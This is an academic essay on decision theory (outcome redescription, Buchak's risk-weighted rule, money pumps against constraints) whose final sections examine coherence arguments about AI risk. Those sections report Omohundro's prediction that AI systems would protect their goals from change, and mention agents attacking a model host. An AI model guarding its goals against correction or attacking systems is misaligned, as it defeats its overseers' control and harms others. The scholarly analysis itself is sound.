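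Mamou argued in 2020 that finding the right description of an outcome is a problem for a separate theory, not for decision theory. As Buchak notes, Savage assumed that an outcome's description includes everything the agent cares about. On Mamou's view, decision theory applies only once we have such a description. Maurice has four outcomes and is consistent if cowardice matters to him, but has three and is irrational if it doesn't. He cannot escape criticism by switching between the two descriptions, because they cannot both contain exactly what matters to him.

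An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the reason for this division. People imagined a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when choosing between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. Theorists usually call these answers inconsistent because both choices offer the same options. Mamou points out that the options are the same only if people care about nothing except the number of deaths. If we used one theory to judge both the description and the choice, we could not tell whether someone had described the problem badly or reasoned badly about it.

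Mamou's view rules out distinctions invented after the fact, but it still allows distinctions based on strange concerns. Filipović notes that Herb cares a lot whether the alternative to Fiat is Volkswagen, so a complete description of his problem includes that fact. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the view conflicts with using money pumps to justify the axioms.

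The 2024 paper generalizes this into a dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine which differences matter, she judges the outcomes twice by the same standard and will hardly ever count as irrational. If something else determines this, we need a theory of which reasons are good, and which ones are good will often depend on context, such as what people in her society regard as cowardly.

Filipović therefore proposes to stop distinguishing outcomes by which alternatives were available. An outcome would be something an agent can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of what else was on offer, and not every rational agent would need transitive preferences. Maurice, for example, might find all three holidays acceptable and take the first one available. Transitivity would remain a substantive requirement where it applies. But a rule of taking the first acceptable option does not determine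 how large a risk of killing is acceptable, which is the question that led defenders of constraints to expected utility.

### Buchak's dilemma

Lara Buchak raises a different problem, about measurement. If outcomes may be redescribed freely, an agent's preferences no longer determine her utilities, but strict limits on redescription leave some seemingly reasonable preferences with no utility function to represent them.

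The four risky rescues show both sides of the dilemma:

- A has a 1 per cent chance of killing one person, a 33 per cent chance of saving five and a 66 per cent chance of saving four.
- B is certain to save four.
- C has a 67 per cent chance of killing one person and a 33 per cent chance of saving five.
- D has a 66 per cent chance of killing one person and a 34 per cent chance of saving four.

The agent prefers B to A but C to D. If outcomes record only whether she has killed and how many people she has saved, these preferences violate the Sure Thing Principle, and no utility function fits them.

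Now let outcomes also record which rescue she chose. Suppose each life saved is still worth 1. Both of the following descriptions then rank the rescues in the order B, A, C, D:

| Utility of killing | Exception | EU of A | EU of B | EU of C | EU of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | −1020 after choosing D | −5.71 | 4 | −668.35 | −671.84 |
| −10 | −30 after choosing A | 3.99 | 4 | −5.05 | −5.24 |

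On the first description, she would let a hundred people die rather than kill one, but on the second she would kill one person to save eleven. Other choices between risky rescues would not show which description is correct, because killing someone after any other rescue would be another outcome with its own utility.

Buchak concludes that we should keep the simpler outcomes and change the rule. Under her rule, we start with the worst result of an act and add each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, the weight might be the square of this probability. If killing has a utility of −10, then A is worth −10 + 0.99² × 14 + 0.33² × 1 = 3.83, while B is worth 4. C is worth −8.37 and D −8.38. The rule therefore fits both of the agent's preferences without distinguishing one killing from another.

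Richard Pettigrew defends redescription using Buchak's own results. Her theorem lets us derive an agent's probabilities, utilities and attitude to risk from preferences over the simpler outcomes. We can then adjust the utility of each outcome for the risk of the act that led to it, so that the act's expected utility equals its value on Buchak's rule. In the example, we could subtract 0.36 from every outcome of A, 3.32 from every outcome of C and 3.14 from every outcome of D. The agent now maximizes expected utility, and her utilities do not depend on comparing outcomes that occur only once. Pettigrew thinks this is also the more natural account, because dislike of risk is a concern like any other, and utility should reflect all of an agent's concerns.

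This answers the charge that nothing determines the utilities, at least for agents who satisfy Buchak's axioms. But the choice of where to put the adjustment remains arbitrary. Instead of subtracting 0.36 from the utility of every outcome of A, we could subtract 36 from that of the outcome in which the agent kills someone. That outcome has a probability of 1 per cent, so A's expected utility would be the same. The choice matters to anyone who wants to know how bad the killing is, and only the agent's reasons could settle it.

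### Does "I killed" pass the test?

To represent a constraint against killing, we must rank the outcome in which the agent kills below the outcome in which someone else does. Broome's test allows this only if the killer's identity makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other.

If outcomes are equally good or bad from everyone's point of view, it is hard to see how my being the killer could make one of them worse. A defender of constraints could reply that goodness may be relative to a person, but Mark Schroeder doubts that this idea makes sense. She could instead loosen the test so that any good reason for a preference is a justifier, whether or not it concerns goodness. Dreier's example of parents who prefer the safety of their own children suggests that it can be reasonable to care about one's own relation to what happens. Portmore's appeal to special responsibility gives the defender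 a similar reason. The loosened test still excludes Herb and requires the defender to give a reason that other people can assess.

The agent might say that she may prefer the outcome in which someone else kills because it would be wrong for her to kill. This is not circular in itself. Maurice relies on the judgement that staying at home would be cowardly before he has any ranking of outcomes, and she can likewise rely on the judgement that killing would be wrong. That judgement supports her preference, the preference supports distinguishing the outcomes, and the distinction lets us represent the constraint by a utility function and apply it to risky acts. The reasoning is circular only if she adds that killing is wrong because its outcome ranks low. Earnest consequentializers do say this, so unlike pragmatic consequentializers such as Lazar, they need a justifier that does not depend on the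 wrongness of the act.

Earnest consequentializers might find independent support in Dreier's non-practical preferences. Suppose the soldier who cannot remember last night learns that either he or a comrade killed an innocent person. Most people would understand if he hoped that he was not the killer. He has no decision to make about the killing, so no verdict about what he ought to do can explain this hope. But the hope may have the wrong source, since he might only want to avoid guilt or punishment. A critic could also say that a decent person would be sorry about the death and not mind which of them had caused it. Even if the hope is reasonable, it need not be strong enough to support a ratio of a thousand to one.

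Someone who rejects constraints will not accept that the killer's identity is a justifier, and Broome's test gives her no reason to change her mind. But the test does restrict people who accept constraints. An agent might be willing to kill with her left hand to save six people, but not with her right. She could describe the two killings as different outcomes and give them different utilities. The requirement of indifference forbids this, because which hand she uses makes no moral difference.

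Filipović's simpler standard also allows outcomes to include the act. It lets outcomes differ in their history, so $100 that a person stole counts as a different outcome from $100 that she was given, because the difference does not depend on what the alternatives were. For the same reason, having killed someone is a different outcome from not having killed anyone.

### Time, risk and refused offers

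A time-relative ranking distinguishes a killing today from a killing by the same agent tomorrow, but a date alone seems a poor reason for a preference. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pains on future Tuesdays. Most people find him irrational, though his preferences could be consistent. An agent resembles him if, on Monday, she counts a killing she would commit on Tuesday as an ordinary death.

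She might answer that she cares about which killing she is deciding on now, not about the date. But on Monday this difference between the two killings favours Tuesday's, and it disappears or reverses once Tuesday comes. It can be a justifier only if what justifies a preference depends on when she considers it. In the case of her own bomb, she has a better reason to refuse, which is that she would be using her victim. That reason supports distinguishing killings that use someone from killings that don't, and this distinction is the same on both days.

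There is a stronger case for distinguishing outcomes by the risk the agent took. If Lazar is right that a likelier killing shows more disrespect, killing someone after taking a 90 per cent risk is worse than doing so after taking a 10 per cent risk, and an agent may rank the two differently. The reason is less clear when the risk does no harm. If nobody was under the bridge, there was no one to disrespect, although the agent was still reckless. Diamond's coin is a similar case, since how someone came to lose a good can matter if it was unfair. But passing Broome's test doesn't solve Buchak's problem, because the agent's choices still reveal only the average utility of the harmful and harmless results of a given risk.

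Refused offers can also make a difference, as Maurice's cowardice shows. In Kamm's case, playing golf neglects a duty only if you could have kept the appointment instead. The agent choosing between the four rescues can say that a killing after A is worse because she could have made sure of killing nobody, and the victim's family could reasonably make the same complaint. In each case the refused option matters because it changes what kind of act the agent performs, and its availability alone would not be enough. The academic who preferred the assistant post to the full professorship, and the full professorship to the associate post, could describe her final contract as "the full professorship after turning down the assistant post". But unless turning it down broke a promise or harmed someone, Broome's test requires her to value this contract exactly as she valued it at the start, and her preferences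 remain circular.

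## Can describing the path protect a constrained agent from a money pump?

Kamm's three options seem to expose a defender of constraints to a money pump, as happened to the academic whose dean charged her for each swap. If an agent turns the verdicts Lazar reports into preferences, a step philosophers dispute, she prefers golf to the risky rescue, the rescue to the appointment, and the appointment to golf.

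A driver will take her to one of the three this afternoon, and he is already heading for the golf course. He charges 1 for each change of destination, and each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay this.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Golf | The appointment | 1 |
| 2 | The appointment | The rescue | 2 |
| 3 | The rescue | Golf | 3 |

She is on her way to the golf course again, and has lost 3. The driver can repeat the offers until she has no money left. Her preferences have not changed, unlike those of the agent who ranked a killing differently on Monday and Tuesday, so the fault seems to lie in the preferences themselves.

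In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson sets a higher standard for such schemes. An otherwise rational agent must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers she would face. If the person making the offers knows more than she does, she can lose money without being irrational.

### Looking ahead

If the agent knows about all three offers, she can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. If she accepted the second offer and set out for the rescue, she would then accept the third and end up playing golf, 3 poorer. She would rather keep the appointment and be 1 poorer, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid 1 for something she likes better than golf, so the driver has not exploited her.

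Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a scheme that defeats this strategy. In our example, the driver is again heading for the golf course, and he announces three offers:

1. She can pay him 1 to take her to the golf course and make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to take her to the rescue instead, for free.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to take her to the appointment instead of golf, for free.

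At the third offer, she would choose the appointment over golf. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the appointment, so she would accept the rescue. This means that refusing the first offer would lead to the rescue, and she prefers paying 1 for golf to the rescue. So she pays 1 to play golf, which she could have done for free by refusing all three offers. In a longer version, the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

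The scheme needs only weak assumptions about her reasoning, because the recommended choice at each stage ends the series. She must stay rational, and expect to stay rational, only at points she can reach without choosing irrationally. Some other pumps work only if she would still trust her own judgement after a mistake.

Someone might object that she could not have played golf for free, because she couldn't make her later self turn down the appointment. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible given her preferences, but he argues that she cannot rely on herself because those preferences are cyclic. Arif Ahmed proposed instead that she should avoid any option that may lead to a result she would never pick in a direct choice among all the available plans. Paying 1 for golf is such a result, since she could plan to play golf for free. But the backward reasoning still applies, because if she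 refuses to pay, she will go on to choose the rescue, which she likes less than paying 1 for golf.

Foresight thus protects her against simple pumps, but she has to give up plans that she prefers to what she gets. In this case it also has the odd moral result that a conscientious person pays the driver not to offer her the chance to keep her appointment.

### Sticking to a plan

She could instead decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. She would play golf and pay nothing. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen was its best-known defender. At the third offer, she has to choose golf although she prefers the appointment, and Gustafsson considers several accounts of how she could do this:

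- *She acts against her preference.* This seems irrational, because her preference already reflects everything she cares about. The plan was a good way of getting what she wanted when she made it, but now she wants something else.
- *Making the plan changes her preferences*, so that she now prefers golf to the appointment. In that case she has given up the circle, as the money-pump argument said she should.
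- *Making the plan leaves her unable to depart from it.* This is hard to believe of an ordinary decision. If she did have a way of tying herself down, it would be a further option at the start, and we could make it too expensive to be worth taking.

Gustafsson applies the second point to evidence that people don't let others pump them for money indefinitely. If they avoid it by changing their preferences, they have learned the argument's intended lesson.

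Resolute choice raises a further problem for a defender of constraints. Under the plan, the agent plays golf when she could keep the appointment, which is the only choice that Kamm's three verdicts forbid. She would save 1 by breaking the rule she was trying to represent.

### A second kind of golf

The agent can also deny that the golf she returns to is the same as the golf she started with:

1. Since golf neglects a duty only if she could have kept the appointment, it is worse after she has given up the appointment than on a day when she had none.
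2. She has four outcomes instead of three. She ranks golf with no appointment first, then the rescue, then the appointment, and then golf after giving up the appointment.
3. This ranking is a line, so she has no circular preferences. If she accepted the driver's third offer, she would not be back where she began, because she would have given up an appointment to play golf.

Outcomes of this kind are path-dependent, meaning that their descriptions include the earlier choices and offers that led to them. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 12, 8, 4 and 0, before subtracting what she pays the driver. In the driver's first scheme, his first offer makes it possible to keep the appointment. Golf is then worth 0 and the appointment is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so she accepts. The rescue is worth 8 − 2 = 6 after a second payment, so she accepts that too. Golf after a third payment would be worth 0 − 3 = −3,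 so she refuses. She has paid 2, but she prefers the result to everything else she could have had.

In the second scheme, paying the driver to make no more offers is a way of giving up the appointment, so golf is worth 0 − 1 = −1. If she refuses, she can have the rescue for free, which is worth 8, so she chooses the rescue. This is one of the two acts that Lazar's rule COST permits when all three options are available, which suggests that the new description captures the moral view and isn't just a way to avoid losses.

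Describing the path would not help an agent who accepted all three of the driver's original offers and then claimed to have bought a new kind of golf. To be consistent, she would have to think that golf after three swaps was better than golf after refusing the first offer, by more than the 3 she had paid. But she gives up the appointment in both cases, and after the three swaps she has also abandoned the rescue, so nothing in her constraint could make that outcome better.

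Path-dependent outcomes create another problem, because an offer can now make her worse off. Golf was worth 12 before the driver mentioned the appointment, and the best she can get after his first two offers is worth 6. She might therefore pay him almost 6 not to make them. She could reply that paying to avoid an obligation is another way of neglecting it, an assumption already used in the calculation for the second scheme. This seems right, but then the description of an outcome must also include how she came to have no appointment to keep.

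### Which histories count?

Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. In a successful pump, the agent ends up with an outcome just like one she could have kept, except that it is worse in some respect, such as money. Golf after a broken appointment differs from golf on a free day in the broken appointment as well as in the 3 she has paid. If she sincerely cares about that difference, her preferences are transitive, and the argument does not target her. Gustafsson accepts that once outcomes include everything an agent cares about, including what she could have chosen earlier, the situations his pumps describe may be impossible.

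He answers by limiting what a rational agent may care about, as Broome does, and acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. He argues that it seems irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake, since having once decided to do something is not by itself a reason to do it. He argues that it also seems irrational to care about avoiding being pumped for its own sake. By the last swap, the agent has already lost the chance to keep what she had for free, so she should ignore that loss like any other sunk cost.

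A broken appointment is different, because the person still waiting for her has a complaint. Having made a promise or killed someone matters whether or not anyone offers her a trade. If one of the driver's swaps had led her to kill a pedestrian, she would not simply be back where she began with 3 less.

Having received an offer does not matter in the same way. If the driver had offered to take her to the cinema, turning him down would not have made golf any worse. The offer of a ride to the appointment matters only because it would have let her keep her promise to be there. An agent who counts every refused offer as part of the outcome has to explain why she would care about those offers if nobody were trying to take her money.

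### Risks already borne

Money pumps also threaten agents who violate the independence axiom, and here the disputed part of the history is a risk. In 1988, Peter Hammond derived the axiom from two assumptions about decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices and chance events an agent will face in order:

- *Only results matter.* If two trees offer the same prospects, she should choose the same prospect in both, whatever the order of the choices and chance events.
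- *Consistency.* At any later point, she should choose as she would if the tree had started there.

The four rescues that depend on a draw from 100 tickets, where the agent preferred B to A but C to D, illustrate the derivation. Suppose she can wait to choose until she learns whether the ticket is higher than 34. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, she chooses between saving four people for certain and taking a 1 in 34 chance of killing one person, with five saved otherwise. This choice is the same whether she started with A and B or with C and D.

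By consistency, she must decide it the same way in both cases. Since only results matter, she must also choose the corresponding prospects if she decides before the draw. So if she prefers B to A, she must prefer D to C. The same reasoning applies whenever two prospects are mixed with the same third one, which gives the independence axiom.

Gustafsson's pumps rely on consistency but not on the other assumption. In one that he traces partly to Hammond, an agent pays to prevent a choice that she knows she would make. Suppose she would save the four for certain if she learned that the ticket was no higher than 34. She now has rescue C, and someone offers to make it final for a fee of 1. If she refuses and the ticket is 34 or lower, she can switch to saving four. She foresees that she would switch, which would turn C into D. She prefers C to D even after paying 1, so she pays, although she could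 have had C for free by refusing and not switching. If she would rather take the 1 in 34 chance, the same pump works with A and B.

Mark Machina replied in 1989 that someone who cares about her prospects as a whole need not ignore the risks she has already borne. In his example, adapted from Diamond's, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children, Abigail or Benjamin, gets a treat, because she prefers this to giving it to either child outright. The coin lands heads, and she gives the treat to Abigail. If she had to choose as though the toss had never happened, she would prefer to toss again, and she would go on tossing forever.

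Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but explains her choice by counting the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, so we don't need to suppose that she cares about branches of the tree she can no longer reach. The textbook chapter *Risk* likewise includes fairness in the outcome, because it takes utility to reflect all of an agent's basic desires. It contrasts this with localism, its name for the common assumption that outcomes include only what an act causes. It suggests that without localism, the money-pump argument for transitivity is also in doubt.

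The two explanations give the same verdict for the mother, but Machina's reply is less convincing for the rescues. An agent who sticks with C would have to say that, because she has just escaped a 66 per cent chance of killing someone, she may now take a 1 in 34 chance that she would otherwise refuse. If Benjamin complains, the mother can tell him that her toss gave him a fair chance. The agent's narrow escape did nothing for the person she might now kill, and he could ask why he should face a risk that she would have spared him if she had not just run a larger one.

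### What is left of the argument

Whether a pump succeeds therefore depends on a prior decision about which parts of the history count. One option is to leave this to the agent, as in Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), which assumes that outcomes include every detail she finds relevant. Filipović argues that anyone who takes this option can no longer use money pumps to justify the axioms. His investor Herb, with his circle of preferences between Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen shares, shows why:

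1. Herb starts with Fiat and pays 1 for each swap until he has Fiat again. This shows that he is irrational only if he has ended up with what he had before, minus 3.
2. What Herb turned down to get Fiat matters to him. If everything he finds relevant belongs in the outcome, he has ended up with a different one.
3. He has therefore not paid for something he could have kept for free, and the pump gives him no reason to change his preferences.
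4. The same is true of anyone with circular preferences who cares about what she turned down, so the pump can't show that transitivity is a requirement of rationality.

We could restore the argument by describing outcomes only as goods that people can exchange, so that a Fiat share is the same whatever Herb gave up for it. Herb has then lost 3, but by that standard so has anyone who goes round Kamm's circle, even for good reasons. Filipović adds that if the correct description leaves out things an agent cares about, obeying an axiom that applies to that description doesn't benefit her by her own standards. He also cites evidence that violating the axioms often doesn't leave people worse off.

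The only other way to keep the argument is to accept Broome's conclusion that some concerns cannot justify a preference, whatever the agent thinks. Followers of Hume must therefore give up either their view of rationality or their best-known argument for the axioms. Gustafsson avoids this choice because he doesn't share their view of rationality. But his money pumps justify the axioms only if his claims about what it is rational to care about are also true, and someone who thinks a refused offer matters in itself will reject those claims.

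Herb and Kamm's agent still differ in practice even if we accept both of their descriptions. Once she has given up the appointment, golf stays worse than the rescue, so she stops at the rescue and the driver earns no more than 2. Herb's feelings depend on the latest alternative. Suppose Fiat instead of Renault is worth 10 more to him than Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Then one round of swaps, which costs him 3, leaves him better off by his own standards than refusing the first offer would have. But when someone offers him Volkswagen again, he dislikes his Fiat shares again and pays for another round. After four rounds he has paid 12 for an improvement worth 10. His preferences are transitive on the finer description, but they protect him only if he looks ahead.

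## Does the same move make coherence arguments about AI empty?

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have used them in what they call a coherence argument, which predicts that sufficiently capable systems will satisfy the axioms because a system that violated them would do worse by its own preferences. But if a fine enough description of outcomes makes Herb's investments consistent with the axioms, it may do the same for anything an AI system does, and then the prediction would not rule out any behavior.

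### From exploitation to goals

In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the assumption that an agent has no weaknesses for others to exploit. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he predicted that AI systems would turn their goals into utility functions and then protect those functions from change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, appealed to a family of theorems which he took to show that agents without consistent probabilities and utilities behave in self-destructive ways. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument, which she does not endorse as it stands, roughly as follows:

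1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility will, in some situations, make choices that are worse by its own standards than others it could have made. It may, for example, pay to go round a circle of swaps.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such choices, because its developers, its own efforts and competition with other systems all work against them.
3. Advanced AI will therefore maximize expected utility, at least roughly.
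4. To maximize expected utility is to pursue a goal, namely the outcomes with high utility.
5. A highly capable system that pursues goals different from ours is dangerous.

Step 3 doesn't require perfect consistency. A system might leave some inconsistencies alone because removing them would take more effort than it was worth. But people should not expect to find exploitable ones in a system much more intelligent than they are, since the system could find them too.

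### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected to step 4. He considers an agent's policy, which is a complete rule for acting: it assigns an action to every possible history of what has happened so far. For any policy at all, he defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

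Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch its left or right arm, in an order that someone fixed in advance by tossing a coin. It scores 10 if it follows its program for ten steps and loses a point for each departure. No other sequence of twitches scores as high, so the robot maximizes expected utility.

The construction needs a small repair if the agent's own acts can end the series. A machine whose program switches it off at the third of ten steps scores 3. If it stayed on, it would lose the third point but could follow its program for the remaining seven steps and score 9, so its actual behaviour would not be the best available. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that this can be fixed by giving 1 to a whole history in which every act follows the program and 0 to every other history.

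Shah also mentions an agent that always chooses the alphabetically first action starting with the letter A. Neither this agent nor the robot seems to have goals, and nobody can exploit them, because they have no preferences that a trader could use against them. The robot could even contain an accurate model of the world, as long as the model didn't affect its twitches. Shah agrees that no one would build such a machine, but step 4 was supposed to follow from the mathematics, not from facts about what people would build.

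This is the Footian Procedure with a computer program in place of a moral theory. Its outcomes include more detail than those in the usual ranking for a constraint. In the bridge case, every killing by the agent gets the same −1000, whereas Shah's function gives a separate score to each act after each possible history.

### What the choice of outcomes decides

If an AI system controlled the explosives on the bridge and obeyed the constraint, it would wreck the bridge to save five people only if the chance of killing a sleeper were at most one in 200. It would maximize expected utility over outcomes that include its acts, so it would satisfy steps 1 to 3 as well as any other system. But it would not kill one person to save five, whereas people might expect a maximizer that counted only lives to do so.

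The table shows whether any utility function fits each of three behaviours. The columns describe the possible outcomes in more detail from left to right.

| Behaviour | Outcomes record who survives and who owns what | Outcomes also record whether the system has killed | Outcomes record the whole history, with every act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves as many people as it can, by killing if necessary | Fits | Fits | Fits |
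| Saves as many people as it can, but will not kill one to save five | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Avoids wasting money, but pays 3 for a series of swaps that returns it to the shares it started with | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

If outcomes include whole histories, step 3 is true of every system, however it behaves. It therefore cannot support step 5, because not every behaviour is dangerous. Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. If the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might be to assign 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, which would not be a catastrophe.

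Step 3 has content if outcomes record only survivors and possessions, because it then implies that a system that would rather rescue five people than one will also kill one person to save five. But this follows only if the system doesn't care whether it does the killing itself. The money pump argument gives no reason to believe that, because a system that does care loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses to kill.

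The theorems leave this gap because they concern how to combine utilities, not which things have utility. If a system chooses between 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. If its ranking is transitive, listing the 100 outcomes in order settles every pair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem adds that 100 numbers are enough to settle every choice between gambles over those outcomes. This is much simpler than listing every choice, but the theorem allows any 100 numbers. Shah argues that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how it ranks particular outcomes, which the theorem does not constrain.

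Broome's limit on which differences may justify a preference would not help predict what AI systems do, because a system with preferences like Herb's could violate that limit and still have no motive to change.

### Coherence in a real agent

Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that it is unclear what it would mean to observe coherence in a real agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences at a single time between gambles with known probabilities, most of which nobody will ever offer. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what an agent with incomplete information does over time. To connect the two, Ngo describes the world as a series of states, where each act leads from one state to the next. An agent's preferences could then concern either single states or trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and acts.

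His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but if she cares about trajectories, she may enjoy the round trip. Yudkowsky used cases like this to illustrate incoherence, so he presumably had preferences over states in mind.

But caring only about states rules out some sensible aims. Suppose someone wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she succeeded, because records from earlier years may be lost or false. Ngo thinks deontologists also care about trajectories. The state of the world a century after the bridge collapsed might be the same whether the agent killed the sleeper or a murderer did.

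Even with preferences over states, it is difficult to show that an agent is incoherent. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. So can an agent with odd enough beliefs, since an observer who sees only a limited number of its choices can always find initial beliefs that would make them sensible. And nobody returns to exactly the same state. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is older and has new memories.

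To give the prediction content, we would therefore have to group states by the features that people consider important, require reasonable beliefs, and forbid too much indifference. Ngo objects that none of these conditions comes from the theorems. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and ask whether a system is goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgement. People make such judgements about one another well enough. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that she changed her mind, not that an ice cream after a refusal is a different good. We can do this because we know roughly what people care about, which we may not know about an AI system.

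### Restricting the utility function

Several people have tried to defend the prediction by limiting what a utility function may depend on. The most direct proposal is that an AI system's utility should depend only on the state of the world. A reader of Shah's post defended this proposal by noting that Yudkowsky's own examples all concern states. Shah replied that this was his point, since the argument relies on an intuition about what AI systems will want. Even the restriction to states isn't enough unless the states are very coarse, because a detailed state could include a record of everything the system had done. The restriction also assumes from the start that the system will not keep a constraint, because a system that cares only about coarse states cannot care whether it was the killer.

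Wei Dai suggested a less restrictive rule, which counts two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as training or natural selection, is likely to distinguish between them. No such process would distinguish a robot twitching left-right-left from one twitching right-left-left, so no utility function on these outcomes ranks only the robot's actual sequence at the top. A function that is indifferent between all outcomes still fits the robot, so Dai's rule also needs Ngo's ban on excessive indifference. But the rule is fairer to constraints than the restriction to states. The people who train an AI system care a great deal whether it has killed anyone, so Dai's outcomes would record this, and a system that refused to kill would count as coherent.

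One could also allow only simple utility functions. Shah expects that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. He still agrees that every object maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

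The difference matters when we try to predict behavior with the function. To write down the robot's utility function for a thousand coin-toss twitches, we need the list of twitches, so we learn nothing from the function that we didn't know from the list. By contrast, someone who knows that a chess program prefers winning can predict that it will take an undefended queen in a position nobody has seen before. The constrained system on the bridge is like the chess program, because "add 1 for each life saved and subtract 1000 for each killing by the system" is a short rule that covers bridges the system has never encountered. Requiring a simple utility function therefore excludes the twitching robot and Shah's function, but not outcomes that contain the system's acts. It also changes the basis of the prediction, because we have to study a system to find out whether a short rule fits it.

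### Preferences as internal states

Grace defends a weaker version of the argument. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant, because an argument can give us reason to expect some behaviour more than others without ruling any out. She also thinks that a system's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and not only on whether an observer could invent some that fit its behaviour.

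She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave the same way for now, but the second will probably drive off when the couple settles the dispute. Similarly, if a creature twitches because its desires conflict, and it can notice and correct this, it has a reason to change, even though some utility function fits everything it has done.

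Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user:

- It offers $5 a week for an ordinary membership.
- It agrees to pay $7 for a better membership that adds morning classes.
- It then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week for less than the first offer included. The program may have valued this exact series of deals. But if its internal mechanism favours better memberships and saving money but weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is losing something it values, and a more consistent version would do better.

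Grace describes three ways this could bring about change. The system might revise its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it might make it more coherent, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that a reformed system will usually resemble its earlier self, with less conflict. For example, a creature that trades one red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. The reformed system will also tend to pursue its aims more forcefully, since it no longer undoes its own work. So she expects coherence to push systems weakly towards goal-directed behaviour, and therefore towards risk.

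If her guess is right, coherence gives a system no particular reason to abandon a constraint. Suppose the system on the bridge sometimes accepts a one in 150 risk of killing and sometimes refuses a one in 300 risk, with five lives at stake each time. By Grace's reasoning, it would probably settle on a maximum acceptable risk between the two. It would then enforce the constraint more consistently, and might also pursue its other aims more efficiently within that constraint.

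How strong the pressure is remains unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, suggests that a system left to itself will become more coherent only under conditions like these:

- It can detect the conflict between its preferences.
- The likely losses are large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
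- It is able to change its preferences.

Humans have not met these conditions very well, since many of their choices still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years. Pressure can also come from a system's owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have wasted money between you. The AI may be consistent in valuing red balls more on Tuesdays, but you have a reason to change it.

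Shah replied that he and Grace mostly agree. He had been arguing that being intelligent doesn't imply having any goals, whereas she argues that something with weak goals will tend to acquire stronger ones. Ngo was less satisfied, because nobody has explained which internal features of a real system count as its preferences. He compared expected utility with the health points of characters in a computer game. Health points are exact, and one can prove that having more is always good. People also have something like health, but a surgeon would not learn much about livers by trying to build an artificial one with as many health points as possible. Another commenter answered that a points system could still be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first, and Ngo accepted that. They disagree about whether utility is as useful for understanding the design of an AI system as it is for describing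 its choices.

### Does training supply the missing premise?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026 and argued that Shah's objection overlooks how AI systems are made. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which grades what a system achieves and strengthens whatever led to good grades. A system that went round in circles would get worse grades, so training would remove the tendency, just as natural selection has removed it from most of what animals do. In his view, training would also remove the exotic preferences over histories that would make going in circles consistent. As evidence, he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the attack succeeded because the agents did not have such preferences.

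One reply divides Yudkowsky's argument into two claims. The first is that a system cares about future results and little else, and the second is that a highly capable system of this kind will behave dangerously. Training may well support the first claim, because developers increasingly reward systems for completing long tasks. But the claim then rests on a prediction about how people will train AI systems. If graders also penalized systems for how they obtained their results, Yudkowsky's reasoning would not imply that training removes concern for how results are obtained. Whether training would leave a reliable concern is a separate question.

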